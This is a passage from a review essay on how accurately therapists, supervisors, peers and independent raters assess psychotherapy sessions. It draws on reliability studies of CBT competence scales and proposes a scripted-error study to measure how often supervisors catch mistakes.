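Unreliable coding could explain a weak correlation for empathy, which is hard to score, but not for open and closed questions. An open question invites the client to talk ("What was that like?"), and a closed one can be answered in a word ("Did that upset you?"). Coders agreed almost perfectly when counting these, with ICCs of 0.98 and 0.97. The staff only had to say whether they had asked more open questions, more closed ones or about the same number of each. In the telephone group, their answers correlated with the coders' results at −0.06 initially and 0.29 a year later. The three-point scale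 was crude, which would weaken any correlation, but the staff had just finished the conversation and still had little idea what sort of questions they had been asking.

*Supervisor versus self‐assessment of trainee competence* (Gonsalvez, Riebel and colleagues, 2023) cites similar results from studies of recorded CBT sessions. Therapists' ratings of their own competence correlated with experts' ratings at only .10 to .15, and with supervisors' ratings at .21 to .27. A correlation of .15 means that therapists' ratings explain about 2% of the variation in experts' ratings.

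Therapists also tend to rate themselves leniently. Hogue, Bobek and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement training and feedback system for implementation of evidence-based treatment*, report that most studies found modest to weak agreement between therapists and observers on the therapists' use of treatment techniques. A handful found moderate correlations, but even there therapists reported using the techniques far more than observers heard them. Beckman and colleagues describe an earlier summary of trials in which addiction counsellors overestimated how much time they spent on proven techniques. Observers rarely heard those techniques, and more often heard counsellors start chats about unrelated subjects.

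### Whether feedback corrects the picture

Beckman and colleagues tested whether therapists misjudge themselves because nobody tells them how they are doing. They randomly assigned staff to the agency's usual group supervision or to six monthly telephone sessions with a supervisor who went through their coded results. Both groups judged themselves slightly more accurately by the end of the year, but the group that received scores improved no more than the other. The highest correlations at the end were in the group without scores, including 0.70 for the balance of reflections and questions.

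That 0.70 comes from 27 people and is the largest of 54 correlations, so it may be partly luck. The study's other weaknesses are that 40% of the staff dropped out, and that the coders knew which group each person was in and also acted as supervisors. But feedback might have failed simply because nobody ever showed the staff their own ratings next to the coders'. A therapist could learn in March that she had asked mostly closed questions without remembering that she had claimed the opposite in February.

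Hogue and colleagues designed a trial that addresses this. Each week, therapists watch a video of five to eight minutes, rate the techniques in it and immediately see the expert ratings. The researchers point out that ordinary clinicians can learn to rate sessions reliably when trained as judges in a laboratory. If so, lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why therapists rate their own sessions inaccurately. Conducting a session leaves less attention for observing it, and people probably judge their own work more kindly than a stranger's. Practice in rating other people's sessions may not solve either problem.

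### Trainees who rate themselves too low

A study by Gonsalvez and colleagues seems to contradict all this. At the end of a placement, 141 Australian clinical psychology trainees rated themselves on 40 skills, on a scale from 1.0 to 4.9. Their supervisors rated them on the same skills, and neither saw the other's ratings. Trainees with fewer than 300 hours of placement experience rated themselves 0.80 points lower than their supervisors did. For those with 300 to 599 hours, the gap was 0.36 points. Trainees with 600 hours or more rated themselves 0.10 points higher than their supervisors did.

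The researchers suspect that beginners feel like impostors, but lenient supervisors could also explain part of the gap between beginners' self-ratings and their supervisors' ratings. Trainees rated themselves about 2.5 on average in the least experienced group and 3.8 in the most experienced. Adjusting for the gap in each group gives supervisors' averages of roughly 3.3 and 3.7. Supervisors therefore saw much less difference between a novice and someone close to qualifying, perhaps because they were encouraging the novices. The study compared different trainees at each stage, so it doesn't show any individual growing more confident.

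No one scored a recording either. Both sides gave an overall impression of months of work, and a trainee can be too modest about that work as a whole while missing particular errors in it. This can happen when trainees direct most of their self-criticism at things that make no difference to the client. Among Foskett's students, for example, Pat disliked how their own head moved on the video, and Alex paid attention to how their own voice sounded.

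The Australian trainees rated themselves relatively low on knowledge, such as diagnosis, and relatively high on relationships and professional attitudes. Gonsalvez and colleagues suggest that trainees may be less aware of inadequacies in relationships and attitudes, or less willing to admit them. Trainees know at once when they can't name the criteria for a disorder, but they can misread a client's tone of voice without noticing, particularly if the client is too polite to object.

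### Whether weaker therapists misjudge themselves more

Gonsalvez and colleagues also cite research suggesting that less competent trainees and professionals have less insight into their deficiencies and are more likely to overestimate themselves. This would weaken supervision based on trainees' accounts, since the people making the most errors would report the fewest. But this pattern can appear even when weak therapists have as much insight as strong ones. Suppose four therapists have no idea how good they are, and all rate themselves 4 out of 6.

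| Therapist | Independent rating | Self-rating | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 4 | −1 |

Therapists A and C made the same guess, but A looks deluded and C looks perfectly self-aware. The effect is nearly as strong at the correlations found for CBT. If self-ratings and expert ratings have the same spread and correlate at .15, then for each point a therapist scores below average on the experts' scale, the self-rating drops by only 0.15 points on average, so the overestimate grows by 0.85 points. Errors in the expert ratings add to the effect, since some therapists score low only because they drew a harsh rater or were recorded on a bad day.

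A better test would be to have weak and strong therapists rate the same recordings of someone else's sessions. If the weaker therapists were less accurate there too, they would probably be missing something about good therapy in general. If they were just as accurate as the stronger ones, their difficulty would be with judging themselves.

The cause matters less to a supervisor deciding which recordings to play. Therapists A and D will both report that the session went fairly well, so a trainee's confidence is almost useless for deciding whose sessions need checking.

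### What therapists report well

Therapists may be right about some of what they do. Castonguay (2017) studied seven clinicians in private practice and 30 of their clients. After the third session, the clinicians predicted which types of technique they would use with each client, and later recalled which ones they had typically used. Both the predictions and the recollections appeared accurate, though the finding is tentative because the study included so few clinicians.

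This is compatible with the poor results above, because knowing which techniques are typical of a whole treatment is easier than knowing how one conversation went. A therapist may correctly report that she sets and reviews homework with a depressed client, and still forget to go back to the activity diary in one session. Her account would be accurate about the treatment but would omit the error. A checklist filled in straight after the session might be enough to jog her memory about concrete steps like this one.

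Reviewing a recording alone, without a supervisor, can also help. Foskett describes a study in which six counsellors rated their sessions lower after watching the video than they had right after the session. In another study, 62 doctoral students transcribed and criticised their own audiotapes. They felt that this made them more aware, though about a quarter also had stronger negative feelings about themselves afterwards. Lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, but a therapist who no longer has to think of the next question is more likely to notice that the client said "It's fine" in a flat voice.

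Trainees reviewing their own recordings are least likely to catch the errors that sound right to them. The therapist who told his client that two promotions proved the client wrong may listen to the tape and hear a good argument. He meant to examine the evidence, he did so, and the client stopped objecting. He won't notice a mistake unless he already knows that the client was supposed to examine the evidence.

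Some supervisors nevertheless wait for trainees to find such errors themselves. In a 1999 survey that Foskett cites, 74% of 90 supervisors had held back criticism of a trainee's clinical skills, and one reason they gave was that they wanted trainees to discover the errors naturally, when they were ready. Waiting is reasonable for a mistake like Alex's, which the trainee could recognise with a small hint. But a therapist who can't tell whether his questions were mostly open or closed is unlikely to find the error without help, and his clients have to put up with it while the supervisor waits.

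## How accurately supervisors judge the sessions they hear

A supervisor who plays the recording can hear a leading question or a flat "It's fine" without relying on the trainee to report it, but may still misjudge what it means. Researchers usually test supervisors' judgment by comparing their scores with those of independent raters. Supervisors may score more generously than the raters, or they may disagree with them about which therapists are better. A clinic can compensate for generous scores by raising its pass mark, but changing the pass mark can't correct a wrong ranking.

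### Supervisors who had written the manuals

In *Do supervisors and independent judges agree on evaluations of therapist adherence and competence*, Dennhag, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) studied 12 supervisors who had co-written the treatment manuals. The supervisors rated 1,350 tapes of 39 therapists, who treated people dependent on cocaine with cognitive therapy, individual drug counselling or supportive-expressive therapy (a psychodynamic treatment). These supervisors should have agreed with independent judges if knowing a treatment thoroughly were enough to produce agreement.

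Supervisors and judges hardly agreed on therapists' competence in cognitive therapy. Across therapists, their scores had a correlation of .137, so one set of scores explained about 2% of the variation in the other. They agreed more on drug counselling, where correlations ranged from .507 to .544, or roughly 26% to 30% of the variation.

The difference between the two treatments is uncertain, and supervisors may have judged both equally well. If the therapists were split evenly, each treatment had 13. With 13 therapists, an observed correlation of .137 is compatible with a true value from about −.45 to .64, and one of .544 with a true value from about zero to .84.

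Supervisors also gave higher scores than the judges in both, except for competence in supportive-expressive therapy. The other gaps ranged from 0.80 to 3.87 in *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.80 puts the average supervisor's score above about 79% of the judges' scores, and 3.87 puts it above practically all of them. A large *d* needn't mean a gap of many points on the scale, because *d* also grows when therapists' scores vary little.

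Only about 9% of sessions had scores from both sides, so some of the disagreement could have come from therapists performing better in some sessions than in others. But the results changed little when the researchers looked only at the sessions that both sides had rated.

Gaps like these could lead supervisors to pass many sessions that the judges would fail. Suppose a clinic sets its pass mark half a standard deviation below the judges' average score, so that the judges fail 31% of sessions. Suppose also that its supervisors score sessions 0.8 standard deviations higher than the judges do, the smallest gap that Dennhag and colleagues found in those two treatments. The supervisors then fail only 10% of sessions. Even if they rank the sessions exactly as the judges do, they pass about two-thirds of those that the judges fail. If their scores correlate with the judges' at only .137, they fail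 about 12% of the sessions that the judges fail, hardly more than the 10% they would fail by choosing at random.

### Whether hearing the session helps

Supervisors in ordinary clinics often rate a session without hearing it. In Chevron and Rounsaville's *Evaluating the clinical skills of psychotherapists* (1983), an early comparison of ways to judge therapists, the supervisors relied on the therapists' own accounts. Their ratings were therefore affected by what the therapists forgot or left out, as well as by the supervisors' own judgement.

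A larger and more recent study included supervisors who had observed sessions and others who had not. Caron, Muggeo and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance between clinician, supervisor and observer ratings of therapeutic competence in CBT*, randomly assigned 59 clinicians working in schools to give anxious young people either CBT or the usual treatment. The clinicians rated themselves after each of 1,898 therapy sessions. Supervisors rated the clinicians' competence after each supervision meeting, 613 times in all, and independent observers scored 395 audio recordings.

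Correlations with the independent observers were low in both groups. In the usual-treatment group, raters agreed more when the supervisor had observed the session and when the clinician was more competent, but neither factor made a difference in the CBT group.

This result is unexpected if listening makes supervisors' judgments more accurate. CBT has named techniques and a planned order, so a supervisor who heard the session should have found good and bad work easier to recognise. One possible explanation is that CBT supervisors already knew what the session should contain and scored what they expected to hear. Another is that they heard the session accurately but had a different idea of competence from the observers'. The researchers assigned clinicians to treatments at random, but this does not make the sessions supervisors observed comparable with the others. If supervisors tended to sit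 in on the clinicians who worried them most, for example, the comparison would mix the effect of listening with the difficulty of the case.

*Cognitive Behavioural Therapy Competency* (Rozek, Serrano and colleagues, 2017) reports a more encouraging result. Five doctoral trainees at a training clinic recorded video of their sessions with patients who had depression or anxiety. Straight after the second session with each of 12 patients, the patient and the trainee scored it on an adapted version of the CTS. A supervisor and a panel of observers later scored the video on the CTS. The supervisor's average didn't differ significantly from the panel's. Trainees scored themselves higher than the panel did, and patients gave the highest scores.

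The supervisor's agreement with the panel is weak evidence that supervisors in general are accurate. There was only one supervisor, a psychologist with more than eight years of experience in CBT, who had trained on the scale with the panel. Both scored the videos after treatment had ended, and the supervisor knew how each patient had done. A supervisor who knows the outcome may judge a hesitant session as tactful if the patient recovered, but as timid if the patient dropped out.

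The statistics are also less reassuring than they seem. The supervisor's average didn't differ significantly from the trainees' either, even though the trainees' average was significantly higher than the panel's. We would expect this if the supervisor's scores fell between the trainees' and the panel's, and 12 sessions were too few to distinguish them from either. The analysis also treated the 48 scores as if they came from 48 different sessions, when each session had four. Comparing the four scores within each session would usually make a consistent gap easier to detect. As with Stargell's spot-checks, similar averages would not show that the supervisor and the panel agreed about which sessions were better.

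Supervisors and therapists both gave higher scores than observers for adherence and competence in a trial of motivational enhancement therapy, a short treatment that uses motivational interviewing to help people change their drug or alcohol use (Martino, Ball and colleagues, 2009, *Correspondence of motivational enhancement treatment integrity ratings among therapists, supervisors, and observers*). The paper also reports that all three groups agreed reasonably well about whether therapists had used several of the treatment's basic strategies. The trial involved 35 therapists at five community clinics and 461 clients, according to *Community program therapist adherence and competence in motivational enhancement therapy*.

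The supervisors in that research programme were trained and certified in the rating system before the trial began. They were still lenient, though they might have been more lenient without the training.

### Loyalty to the trainee

The obvious explanation for high scores is that supervisors like their trainees, or at least have to keep working with them. *Evaluation of Psychology Practitioner Competence in Clinical Supervision* describes leniency and the halo effect among the systematic problems in supervisors' ratings. Supervisors also have a stake in the result. A supervisor who has spent months teaching a trainee to set homework, and then gives that trainee a 2 for it, is partly judging their own teaching. Rozek and colleagues add that supervisors often help plan the treatment, which may lead them to overrate how well the trainee carries it out.

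Leniency can be hard to see from supervisors' reports alone. Kelleher, Hayde and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive–behavioural therapy by psychiatric trainees*, reviewed eight and a half years of reports on trainee psychiatrists learning CBT at an Irish hospital. Supervisors gave 52 trainees an average score of 4.6, where 3 was enough to count as competent. The trainees may have been good, since they treated selected cases under supervision and the CTS-R ratings available for 22 of them supported the reports. But it is easier to agree that a group is comfortably above the competence threshold than to agree on which trainee is weakest.

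Loyalty can't explain everything Dennhag and colleagues found if it makes a supervisor equally lenient with all her trainees, because uniform leniency doesn't lower her correlation with an independent judge. Loyalty would lower it only if it varied, for example if she added two points for a trainee she enjoys working with and none for one who argues. That may well happen, but then a clinic couldn't tell much from her average leniency about how badly she ranks her trainees. It would have to compare her ratings of several trainees with an independent rater's.

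The exception for supportive-expressive therapy is also a problem. Its supervisors presumably liked their trainees as much as the other supervisors did, yet they gave competence scores no higher than the judges'. The most likely reason may be the small number of supervisors. Twelve divided among three treatments would be about four for each, so a few strict supervisors could cancel out the leniency of the rest.

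People who have never supervised the therapist can also be lenient. In a trial of twelve-step counselling for stimulant users, therapists scored themselves and were also scored by their supervisors, raters attached to the study, and outside raters. The outside raters were the most critical and agreed best with a designated expert. Therapists scored their own adherence lower on average than their supervisors or the study's raters did. Personal loyalty therefore can't fully explain the leniency in this trial. Some of it may come from wanting a treatment or project to work, which would affect a study's raters as easily as a supervisor.

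### What the supervisor knows about the case

Knowing the case might also lead supervisors to disagree with outside raters. An outside rater may mark a therapist down for letting a client talk about her dog for ten minutes, while a supervisor who knows that the client barely spoke in the first three sessions gives a higher score. The supervisor's score is more accurate here, but a researcher who took the outside rater as the standard would count it as leniency.

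Knowing the case can also mislead supervisors, because they may fill in what the trainee meant to do. If the supervisor and trainee agreed last week that the trainee would ask about the husband's temper, the supervisor may hear "And how are things at home?" as the start of that conversation. An outsider with only the recording hears a vague question that the client brushes aside.

The correlations can't show which of these happens more often, because both lower agreement. Researchers could give some independent raters a summary of the case and others only the recording. If the informed raters' scores were closer to the supervisor's, knowledge of the case would explain part of the gap. Researchers could then test whether that knowledge made the scores more accurate by checking which group's scores better predicted the client's progress. Everyone would need to score the session before the outcome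 was known, unlike the supervisor in Rozek and colleagues' study, who scored afterwards.

### What the scale leaves to the rater

A third explanation is that the scales are vague, so two careful raters can hear the same session and choose different scores. On the guided discovery item in the Beck Institute manual, a therapist who relied "too heavily" on persuasion and debate scores 2, and one who helped the patient see new perspectives "for the most part" through guided discovery scores 4. Suppose a therapist argues with his client about promotions for three minutes, then spends six minutes asking good open questions about what the client's colleagues have said. A rater who thinks three minutes of debate is too much would give a 2, while one who thinks six good minutes out of nine counts as "for the most part" would give a 4.

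If vagueness is the main problem, raters should agree better about whether a therapist did something than about how well. Martino and colleagues' results fit this, since their raters agreed reasonably well on whether several basic strategies were present. Dennhag and colleagues' higher correlation for drug counselling also fits, if drug counselling does involve more concrete tasks than cognitive therapy. However, the supervisors in Dennhag and colleagues' study gave higher scores than the judges in both treatments, whereas vague wording alone would make some scores too high and others too low. Loyalty or optimism would also be needed to explain why the supervisors' scores were consistently higher.

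A more specific scale should also improve agreement. *Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools* (Roth, Myles-Hooton and Branson, 2019) compared the CTS-R with two new scales from University College London (UCL), one for general therapeutic skills and one for CBT. Each item on the new scales came with descriptions of specific things a therapist might do. Six raters scored the same 25 recordings, from 14 trainees on a one-year CBT course, without seeing one another's scores.

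Raters agreed no better on the new scales than on the CTS-R. The ICC for a single rater was .42 for the CTS-R, .39 for the new CBT scale and .27 for the scale of general skills. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the raters had used the CTS-R for years and had little training on the new scales. But the developers wanted scales that clinics could use without extensive training, and clear descriptions did not make up for the raters' lack of training.

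All six raters were clinical psychologists accredited in CBT. They had 6 to 14 years of experience as clinicians and at least three years as tutors who routinely marked trainees' recordings. They met every year to make their CTS-R scoring more consistent. One rater agreed poorly with the others throughout, but leaving her out raised the ICC for the CTS-R only to .52.

Roth and colleagues asked the raters to explain each score, which makes this study more informative than most. Some disagreements arose when a therapist used a skill well at one point and badly at another. Some raters averaged the two, while others scored the best or worst example.

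Raters also disagreed about how to score a technique that was used skilfully but on the wrong problem. For example, the woman who called her husband's temper "fine" might spend 20 minutes with her therapist testing the thought "If I don't sleep, I'll lose my job." The therapist sets up the exercise very well, but it has little to do with her main difficulty. Some of Roth's raters gave this sort of session a high score for the skilful setup, and others gave it a low score because the therapist had chosen the wrong material.

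In other cases, one rater noticed an important issue that both the therapist and another rater of the same recording had missed. Better wording on the scale could settle whether raters should average good and bad examples, but it is less likely to help a rater who never noticed that the client had hinted at something.

### How far to trust the independent raters

Roth and colleagues' figures also raise a doubt about every comparison so far. We can call supervisors inaccurate for disagreeing with independent raters only if those raters are accurate, and raters often disagree among themselves.

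In *How Reliable Are Therapeutic Competence Ratings?*, Kühne, Meister and colleagues (2019) combined 20 coefficients and got a pooled ICC of .82, which looks good. They also found severe heterogeneity, meaning the results differed between studies by much more than chance would explain. A supervisor therefore can't assume that .82 applies to her own clinic, particularly because most of the studies trained their raters and many supervisors have had no such training.

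Rating conditions seem to account for much of the difference. Roth and colleagues cite Loades and Armstrong's (2016) review of 20 studies, in which ICCs for the CTS and its variants ranged from .40 to .98. They also describe a 2006 depression trial by Dimidjian and colleagues that used two raters from the research team and one outside expert.

| Raters | How they worked | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Dimidjian's two in-house raters | Together, on one research team | .94 |
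| The same two plus an outside expert | Outsider not part of the team | .47 |
| Studies pooled by Kühne and colleagues | Mostly after training | .82 |
| *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)* | After ten hours of training; 13 recordings scored twice | .77 |
| Studies reviewed by Loades and Armstrong | Varied | .65 (median) |
| Roth and colleagues' six tutors, on the CTS-R | Separately, with yearly meetings | .42 |

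The Dimidjian result is the most instructive because adding the outsider halved the ICC, even though all three raters were experts who had trained others in CBT and helped to develop it. The two in-house raters had evidently come to share a standard that differed from the outsider's. The figures don't show whose standard was better. Supervisors who all trained together at one clinic might achieve an ICC of .94 and still approve of a bad habit they had all learned from the same teacher.

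Rozek and colleagues avoided disagreement in another way, by having a panel discuss each item and agree on one score. The panel consisted of two CBT experts, a doctoral student and two research assistants with bachelor's degrees. Discussion can help the panel catch something that one member missed, but it leaves no record of how much the members disagreed at first. The assistants may also have deferred to the experts, who led the group.

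Unreliable raters make supervisors look less accurate than they are. Roth's raters correlated with one another on the CTS-R at .44 on average. If that is the reliability of one rater, even a supervisor who scored the true quality of every session perfectly would be expected to correlate with that rater at only about .66, the square root of .44. A researcher who expected a correlation near 1 would wrongly conclude that this supervisor was mediocre.

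Even after this correction, the correlation for the cognitive therapy supervisors is low. Dividing the observed .137 by .66 gives about .21. With judges as reliable as Kühne and colleagues' pooled figure, the result is .15. Comparing therapists usually involves averaging over several sessions, which makes the judges' scores more reliable, so their unreliability explains even less of the low correlation. The small number of therapists is a better reason to doubt the result than the quality of the judges.

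Supervisors may seem lenient only because the raters they are compared with are too harsh, and raters can be harsh even when they are consistent. But supervisors gave higher scores than independent raters in most of the comparisons in cocaine treatment and motivational enhancement, and higher scores than outside raters in twelve-step counselling. Different teams supplied the raters, so it is unlikely that all of them were too strict. More likely, something about supervising a therapist, or about belonging to the project, raises the scores supervisors give.

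Roth and colleagues conclude that scores from a single rater are not good enough for deciding whether a trainee qualifies. They suggest safeguards such as a second person marking the recording without seeing the first mark. They are less worried about using the scales for teaching, because feedback on what to improve would still be useful. That seems right if two supervisors hear the same fault and disagree only about whether it deserves a 2 or a 3, but not if one of them missed the fault or criticised something that was sound.

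### The number nobody has measured

None of these studies reports how many specific errors a supervisor caught. A supervisor could match an independent judge's total of 38 while missing a client's hint about suicide that the judge noticed, and marking the therapist down for a slow start that the judge didn't mind. A supervisor who scored the session ten points higher than the judge but wrote down every mistake would be much better for that client.

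Roth and colleagues came closest, because they collected written reasons and found that raters differed in which issues they picked up. They describe this as one cause of differing scores but don't count how often it happened. Written reasons like these could still give a rough estimate of the share of errors a rater catches, through a method ecologists use to count fish. If one rater lists 10 errors in a session, another lists 8, and 4 appear on both lists, then the first rater found 4 of the 8 errors that the second rater found. Her catch rate is therefore about 50%, and the session contained about 20 errors (10 × 8 / 4).

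The estimate assumes that everything on the lists is an error and that a rater's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other rater found it. The second assumption is probably false. Both raters will hear a therapist shout, for example, and both may miss a flat tone of voice. If so, their lists overlap more than they would if the raters' findings were independent, and the estimate is too low for the number of errors in the session and too high for the share each rater catches. It also leaves out any error that neither rater is able to detect.

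Researchers can include those errors only if they know in advance where they are. Medical educators have done this by scripting them. For *How accurate are faculty evaluations of clinical competence?*, Herbers, Noel and colleagues filmed a simulated examination in which a resident, a doctor in specialist training, displayed scripted strengths and weaknesses. Thirty-two full-time hospital teachers watched the video, wrote comments on an open form, and handed it in before answering detailed questions. The order matters because a viewer who has read a question such as "Did the resident ask about allergies?" knows what to look for.

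In *How well do internal medicine faculty members evaluate the clinical skills* (1992), a structured form made teachers' observations of residents more accurate, but a training video did not. Even with the form, the teachers disagreed about how competent the residents were. Noticing an error and judging how much it matters therefore seem to be separate abilities, and a checklist may help with the first but not much with the second.

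In a later experiment with somewhat better results, two groups of 40 hospital teachers had an hour's training and, two to three weeks later, scored six scripted videos of residents. The group whose form had prompts, descriptions of behaviour and fewer scoring levels was better at telling unsatisfactory performances from satisfactory ones. But the teachers were judging whole performances, as with the pass or fail at a therapy clinic, rather than counting errors.

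Therapy is harder to script than a medical examination. A script can specify whether a doctor listens to the patient's lungs, but a therapist's question may be harmful only because of how the client said the previous sentence. No published study of therapy supervisors appears to have used scripted errors, although AI researchers plant errors to test language models as reviewers. Such a study would need a few features that have proved workable in the medical studies and a few that are specific to therapy.

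Actors would perform perhaps eight complete CBT sessions, in which the researchers would plant about 20 varied errors, such as a forgotten activity diary, an argument presented as guided discovery, a missed signal in a client's voice, or an offer of a private phone number. Some sessions would have three or four errors and at least two would have none, because a supervisor who expects a mistake in every session will listen more suspiciously than usual. Clinicians who had not helped write the scripts would watch the sessions first to confirm that the planted errors were errors and that the rest of each session was sound. Where the clinicians disagreed, the researchers would drop the item or report it separately.

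Each supervisor would then watch alone, stopping the recording to note the time and the problem whenever something seemed wrong. Comparing these notes with the answer key would give the catch rate, and notes about moments without errors would give the false alarm rate. The supervisor would fill in the CTS only afterwards. The researchers could then see whether supervisors whose scores agree more closely with the experts' also catch more errors, as clinics assume when they trust those supervisors.

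Thirty supervisors judging 20 errors each would produce 600 judgements. If they caught 60% of the errors, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way, assuming the judgements were independent. The real margin would be wider, since some supervisors are sharper than others and some errors are easier to hear. Each of the four kinds of error would have 150 judgements and a margin of at least 8 points. That would be enough to show, for example, that supervisors catch most ethical breaches but only a third of missed signals.

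Researchers can't use a scripted video to test whether loyalty affects a supervisor's judgment, because she has no relationship with the actor. They would need real recordings from the supervisor's own trainees, with the clients' consent, and a panel of outside clinicians to prepare the answer key. Each supervisor would review some of her own trainee's sessions and some of a stranger's. If she caught fewer errors in her own trainee's sessions than other supervisors caught in the same sessions, leniency would be affecting what she notices as well as the score she gives.

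The researchers would also have to record the feedback meeting. A supervisor might note privately that the trainee offered a client his phone number, then spend the meeting discussing homework. The catch rate would then be higher in the notes than in the meeting, and only the errors raised in the meeting give the trainee something to correct.

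## Whether the reviewer must be more skilled than the trainee

Experienced supervisors are scarce, and clinics could review far more recordings if trainees could check one another's. This would work only if a reviewer can notice mistakes without being a better therapist than the one on the recording, which many senior clinicians doubt. But expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy, since even supervisors who had co-written the treatment manuals disagreed with independent judges.

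### Four advantages

A therapist told his client that two promotions proved the client's fears wrong. His supervisor might catch this error for any of four reasons. She may be a better therapist, who would have asked the client what he made of the promotions. She may be good at judging other people's sessions without being a better therapist, as some football scouts can spot talent without having played well. She may have trained on the rating scale and remember that therapists lose marks on it for relying on debate. Or she may have noticed because she only had to listen, while the therapist also had to work out what to say next.

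Some of a reviewer's advantages over the trainee are much easier to acquire than others. Any fellow trainee can listen to the recording without having to reply, and can learn a rating scale in a few days, but becoming a good therapist takes years. Skill at judging sessions may grow along with skill at therapy, or it may need separate practice. Comparing experts with novices seldom shows which, because the experts are usually practising therapists who have also rated many sessions.

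### Students and experts rate the same role-plays

Researchers at the University of Potsdam made one of the largest comparisons. They filmed 69 psychology students, most of whom had never treated anyone, practicing two CBT techniques on actors. The actors were undergraduates in other subjects who had spent 12 hours learning to portray depression. Each role-play lasted about 20 minutes, and the study produced 359 videos.

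Six raters scored every video on a German version of the CTS. Two were licensed CBT therapists with 14 and 8 years of practice. The other four were final-year clinical psychology students with no specific CBT training, who worked in two pairs. All six attended a workshop on the scales, then met in their pairs for six more hours of training over the year. A supervisor guided these meetings for the experts and one pair of students, while the other pair discussed their ratings on their own.

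| | Experts | Supervised students | Unsupervised students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 10 hours | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Average CTS item score (0 to 6) | 2.68 | 2.69 | 3.42 |
| Agreement within the pair (ICC) | .72 | .78 | .66 |
| Agreement with the experts (ICC) | | .86 | .68 |

The supervised students gave almost exactly the same average score as the experts. They also agreed with each other more than the experts did, both on the CTS and on a scale for the relationship between therapist and client. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because these scales cover the more complex skills. Basic communication was the only area where the experts agreed with each other more.

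Each ICC in the table is for the average of two scores. For raters working alone, the ICC is about .56 between the two experts, .64 between the two supervised students, and roughly .6 between an expert and a supervised student. A student therefore agreed with an expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

The unsupervised students rated the role-plays 0.74 points higher per item than the experts did, or about 8 points out of 66 over the 11 items they used. If scores followed a bell curve and the usual CTS threshold of 39 applied, the experts would pass about 17% of the role-plays and these students would pass about 43%. The German scale has slightly different items, so the threshold is only illustrative.

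Leniency also explains most of the unsupervised students' lower agreement with the experts, because this form of the ICC penalises it. Without that penalty, the ICC rises from .68 to about .84, as estimated from the published averages and standard deviations. The students ranked the role-plays much as the experts did, but were more generous about what deserved a 3.

A longer workshop or regular supervision might have corrected this, but we can't tell which from the study because the students with the shorter workshop also had no supervision. With only two students per group, one naturally generous rater could also account for much of the gap. To separate these explanations, researchers would need several raters in each of four groups, covering long and short workshops with and without supervision.

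The changes over the year are weak evidence that supervision mattered. Agreement between the unsupervised students gradually fell as they rated more videos, so practice alone didn't make them more consistent. Agreement between the supervised students improved and levelled off after about 200 videos. However, the experts were also supervised, and their agreement fell after about 140. The researchers suggest that raters may have grown tired of watching the same tasks.

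Other research also suggests that learning a scale is an advantage in itself. *Training Effects with the Observer-Rated Cognitive Errors and the Coping Action Patterns* followed raters through six months of training on two other scales. Their agreement improved during basic training and, by a smaller amount, while they calibrated their scores against one another. Kühne and colleagues, though, found no feature of the studies they reviewed that reliably explained why agreement varied.

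The Potsdam raters had more trouble rating empathy. The unsupervised students' ICC with each other was .39, against .67 for each of the other pairs. Raters had to decide, for instance, whether the therapist's words and actions would make the patient feel able to trust them, which depends heavily on personal impression. The researchers also gave the supervised students additional close-ups of both faces for half of the videos, but their agreement was no better. Faces could still be informative, because two raters can agree equally well on a total score whether or not either saw the client wince.

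Real therapy is harder to judge than these role-plays, which were short and followed a known plan. *Reliability of adherence and competence assessment in cognitive behavioral therapy* (Weck, Hilling and colleagues, 2011) examined how raters' clinical experience affects their ratings. In this and related experiments, trained students rated therapists with satisfactory to high reliability, especially when the therapist was doing something basic, like explaining a disorder to a client. But with real clients and more experienced therapists, students agreed with experts less than they did in Potsdam.

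Researchers draw different lessons from this work. *Therapeutic adherence and competence scales for Developmentally Adapted Cognitive Processing Therapy* cites a study from the same group as strongly recommending expert raters, particularly for competence. But in the trial described in *Comparative effectiveness of cognitive and dynamic therapies for major depressive disorder*, all the judges of competence are graduate students. They are advanced students trained in the therapy they rate, and three of them score each session, which makes up for some of the unreliability of any one student. A clinic that asks a single beginner to review a colleague has neither the advanced training nor the additional raters.

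### Lay therapists rate one another

Final-year psychology students already know a good deal about mental health. Singla, Weobong and colleagues (2014), in *Improving the scalability of psychological treatments in developing countries*, studied 19 lay therapists in Goa, India, who had no professional background in mental health. After a three-week course, the therapists delivered two short treatments in primary health centres, one for harmful drinking and one for depression.

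Every week, small groups listened to a complete recording of one member's session, averaging about 43 minutes. Typically, three or four peers and an expert independently scored the session from 0 to 4 on skills specific to the treatment and general ones such as empathy, then discussed it. The therapist had scored it before the meeting. Experts led the groups in the first stage of the study, and peers took turns leading them in the second and third. The six experts had delivered therapy for almost ten years on average.

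Altogether the groups rated 189 sessions. The table gives the peers' average score first in each cell, then the experts'.

| Skills | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking treatment | 1.88 / 1.72 | 2.24 / 2.17 | 2.27 / 2.18 |
| Depression treatment | 2.00 / 1.76 | 2.20 / 1.91 | 2.32 / 2.21 |
| General skills | 2.36 / 2.16 | 2.56 / 2.30 | 2.67 / 2.56 |

Peers gave higher scores than experts throughout. All three gaps were statistically significant in the first stage, but none was in the third. Singla and colleagues conclude from this that lay therapists can learn to assess one another's sessions as well as experts do.

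The scores don't quite support that. A gap can stop being significant because it has shrunk or because the estimate is too imprecise. For general skills, the final gap was about 0.10 with a margin of error of 0.11, so it could have been anywhere from nothing to 0.21, which was its size at the start. The same is true of the other two gaps. After the first stage, Singla and colleagues also kept only the therapists who did well enough in role-plays, so the later peers may have been better judges from the start.

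Similar averages can also hide disagreement about the worst sessions. In the last stage, the experts' scores for general skills ranged from 1.60 to 4.00, while the peers' averages ranged from 2.08 to 3.40. The peers' range was narrower partly because averaging several people's scores pulls in the extremes. But if a clinic had stepped in whenever a session scored below 2, the peers would not have flagged any of the 60 sessions. The experts would have flagged about eight, assuming their scores followed a bell curve.

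The experts were an imperfect standard, since their agreement with one another was only about .6 on the depression sessions that two of them scored. Peers agreed with one another about as well. All the raters knew whose session they were hearing, so loyalty or tact could have affected both groups' scores.

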